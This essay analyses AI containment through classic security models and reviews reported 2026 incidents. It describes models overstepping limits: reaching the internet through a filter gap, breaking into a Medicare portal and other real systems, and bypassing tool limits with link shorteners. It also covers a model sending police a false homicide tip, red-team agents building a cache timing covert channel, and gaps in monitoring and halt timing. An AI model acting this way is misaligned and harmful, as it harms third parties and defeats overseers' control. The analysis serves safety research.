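Useful work needs a way for data to move up from untrusted to trusted. David Clark and David Wilson supplied one in their 1987 model, based on business accounting. Only certified procedures may change protected data, and a certified procedure that receives unprotected data must either turn it into valid data or reject it. A proof checker fits this description almost perfectly, since it takes in a file of unknown quality and lets through only theorems, but a test suite fits it badly because it would pass the program with the secret trigger as well as the one without it.

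The Clark-Wilson model requires a person to certify each procedure, which moves the difficulty to certification. Someone has to decide that the checker is sound, that the formal statement matches what people meant, and that the specification omits nothing important. The model also separates duties, so whoever certifies a procedure may not carry it out. A company that has one copy of an AI model write code and another copy review it separates these duties in name only, because both copies may share the same blind spots or hidden objective.

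Biba's rules fit least well when a person reads the AI's answer. An operator who reads an AI's recommendation and then types a command into a trusted system has moved unreliable data to a higher level, but the system records the command at the operator's level. To apply the looser version of the rules consistently, the company would have to treat anyone who had read the AI's answers as no more reliable than the AI, and bar them from giving commands to the systems it most wants to protect.

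## The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents had acted on outside computer systems without permission. Most happened during training or testing, when companies run models in sandboxes, the closest thing to an AI box in common use.

### A gap in the network filter

On September 20 an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during a training run. Its task involved searching the web, and the sandbox was supposed to send every request to an offline copy. The model found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

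Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, but the system that should then have automatically ended the run failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

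Lampson's defence fails if the list of paths has a gap, and this list had one. But the traffic that passed through the gap was ordinary internet traffic, which OpenAI's monitors could recognise. A covert channel is harder to spot because nobody expects the path to carry messages.

The closest match to Lampson's covert channel came from a test in which OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents communicated through the timing of the processor's cache, with no network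 or shared files.

This is nearly the same technique that Lampson credited to Fraser, except that it uses the cache instead of the system load. It is also one of the timing channels that the seL4 proof did not cover. The sender had a willing receiver, which a lone boxed AI would normally lack. The result shows that current models can build a covert channel, but because these agents were assigned to attack the sandbox, it is little evidence of whether a model would do so unprompted.

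### Connections that were already open

In most of the other cases, the model didn't have to find a way onto the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

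*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

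On October 9 Anthropic reported less serious actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and judged the real-world impact minimal.

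The link-shortening cases don't fit neatly into one class. Anthropic had given Claude the tool, so the connection was permitted, but Claude used it in a way the tool's limits should have prevented.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It used a police tip form to say that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

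In this case, the incomplete list was a list of forbidden actions. Lampson's masking rule would have prevented the tip, because a person would have had to write the contents of the form before Claude could send it. The rule would also have made the exercise pointless, since Claude's job was to think of the tasks.

#### The Medicare portal

The case with the largest political consequences began on June 18 (June 19 in Australia), when an internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance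 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept access.

An agent researching public spending would normally need the web, so its connection was probably deliberate. The flaw was in the agency's server, so a list of the sandbox's own openings would not have included it. Lampson's supervisor controls one machine, but when a program can reach the internet, a complete list would have to include every flaw in every system the program can reach.

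The data also moved in the opposite direction from Lampson's leak, because the agent fetched data that nobody had given it. Lampson assumed that designers could already prevent such access. The Medicare breach was a failure of that older and supposedly easier kind of protection, so covert-channel theory does little to explain it.

None of these accounts describes a model talking an employee into releasing it, as Yudkowsky did in his games. People contributed to the failures by misunderstanding each other about a network connection, or by leaving form submissions off a list of prohibitions. The false tip was meant to deceive people, and it might have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person, but it was unrelated to escaping containment.

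### Whose purpose the actions served

Lampson's hostile service acts on behalf of its owner. In most of the 2026 cases, the company running the model had also made it, so the owner and the customer were the same company. Nobody outside was waiting for a message. Those at risk were third parties, such as an Australian agency and a police department, which have no role in Lampson's scenario.

Most of the models appear to have been pursuing their assigned tasks. The Medicare agent was looking for spending data when it broke into a source of such data. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned in the four incidents it studied, even though the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises", sometimes tried to stop the task, and did not try to conceal what they had done.

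Claude's instructions had falsely told it that everything around it was simulated, but that can't fully explain its actions. When Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a more general cause in July: the persistence that helps a long-running model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observed that models were mostly leaving their sandboxes to tell people that they had finished a task. That is reassuring about their motives, but he pointed out that these messages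 were also how people noticed the escapes, and that a more strategic model would not give itself away.

Lampson's customer knows what a dishonest service would try to get, but Anthropic had to study transcripts afterwards to judge what its models had been trying to do, even though it had trained them itself.

### Traces that nobody read in time

Lampson expected a leak to leave no signs, but the 2026 actions left many, including transcripts, altered systems and a written message to the police. The companies were still often slow to notice them.

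| What the model did | When | How long it took the developer to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from an OpenAI training run | September 20 | 15 minutes |
| Broke into the Medicare portal | June 18 | Up to eight weeks |
| Sent the false murder tip | July 18 | About two months, including the time taken to report it |
| Broke into a real system during an Anthropic exercise | January | About seven months |

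The September case is the only one in the table that live monitoring caught. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and found the Medicare breach. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not write to Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff there read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and several security bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

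Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, IT Pro, 2026).

A search for incidents can easily miss one, as Anthropic's did. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These contained a fourth incident, the January one. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the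 9.2 million, about 2%, that an initial scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That is good evidence about the kind of behaviour Anthropic was looking for. The initial scan searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, but a model that signalled through a processor's cache would leave none. The finding that Claude never concealed evidence has a similar weakness, because a model that concealed its actions would be less likely to appear among the known incidents.

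### Offline training and a central halt

OpenAI began tightening its sandboxes after the Hugging Face incident. By August 18, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, required stronger isolation for any work that runs untrusted code, and rearranged its networks so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet. It had also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

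Those measures did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and it continually tests the containment with its strongest models. In November it announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would also attack its defences using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

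Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like that described in its October report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a program that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

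A security engineer in the 1970s would have recognised much of this. Cutting the connection is close to Lampson's total isolation, and giving the model a stored copy of the web resembles his idea of switching a service to a private copy of a file, so that nothing the service does to the copy affects anyone else. Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical, but it is easier to accept in training, because the model is practising and an out-of-date copy of the web is often good enough.

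The isolation still isn't total in Lampson's sense, because a model in training uses processors, tools and scoring programs that other jobs may share. The testing agents could signal through the cache because of this kind of sharing.

The 35-second halt also depends on a person or program ordering it. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the work. If both steps took the full time, an agent could run for an hour before the halt. At 100 bits per second, the rate the Orange Book called high, it could leak more than 5,000 64-bit encryption keys in that hour, and an ordinary internet connection is far faster. The halt would be much more effective against the theft of a large model's weights,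 or against an agent that needs hours to break into a network.

### Work that needs the live internet

Offline training protects outsiders only while the model is in training. Customers buy agents to make bookings, place orders, and write and repair things on real systems, which an agent cannot do with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI distinguishes its research environments from the ones customers use, and after release it relies on other safeguards, including further safety training and monitoring. If a released agent encountered a flawed government server, it would have the same opportunity as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and its safeguards would have to stop it from breaking in.

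Keeping a model offline also makes it harder to learn how it would behave online. We know how the agents behaved on real websites because they had access to them. A copied web can reproduce the pages, but a capable model may work out that no real people are using it. The model might then learn in training that breaking into systems there does no harm, and keep doing it on real systems, where it does. This is a guess about future training, but Anthropic's edited transcript gives some reason to take it seriously, since Mythos 5 kept attacking even as the signs that the systems were real became clearer.

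Neither isolation nor a faster halt checks the answers and code that people take out of the sandbox. OpenAI's broader plans address some of what containment leaves out. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it, and includes guidelines for investigating misaligned behaviour. Writing down the assumptions helped in September, when OpenAI could see at once which had failed. OpenAI admits that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.
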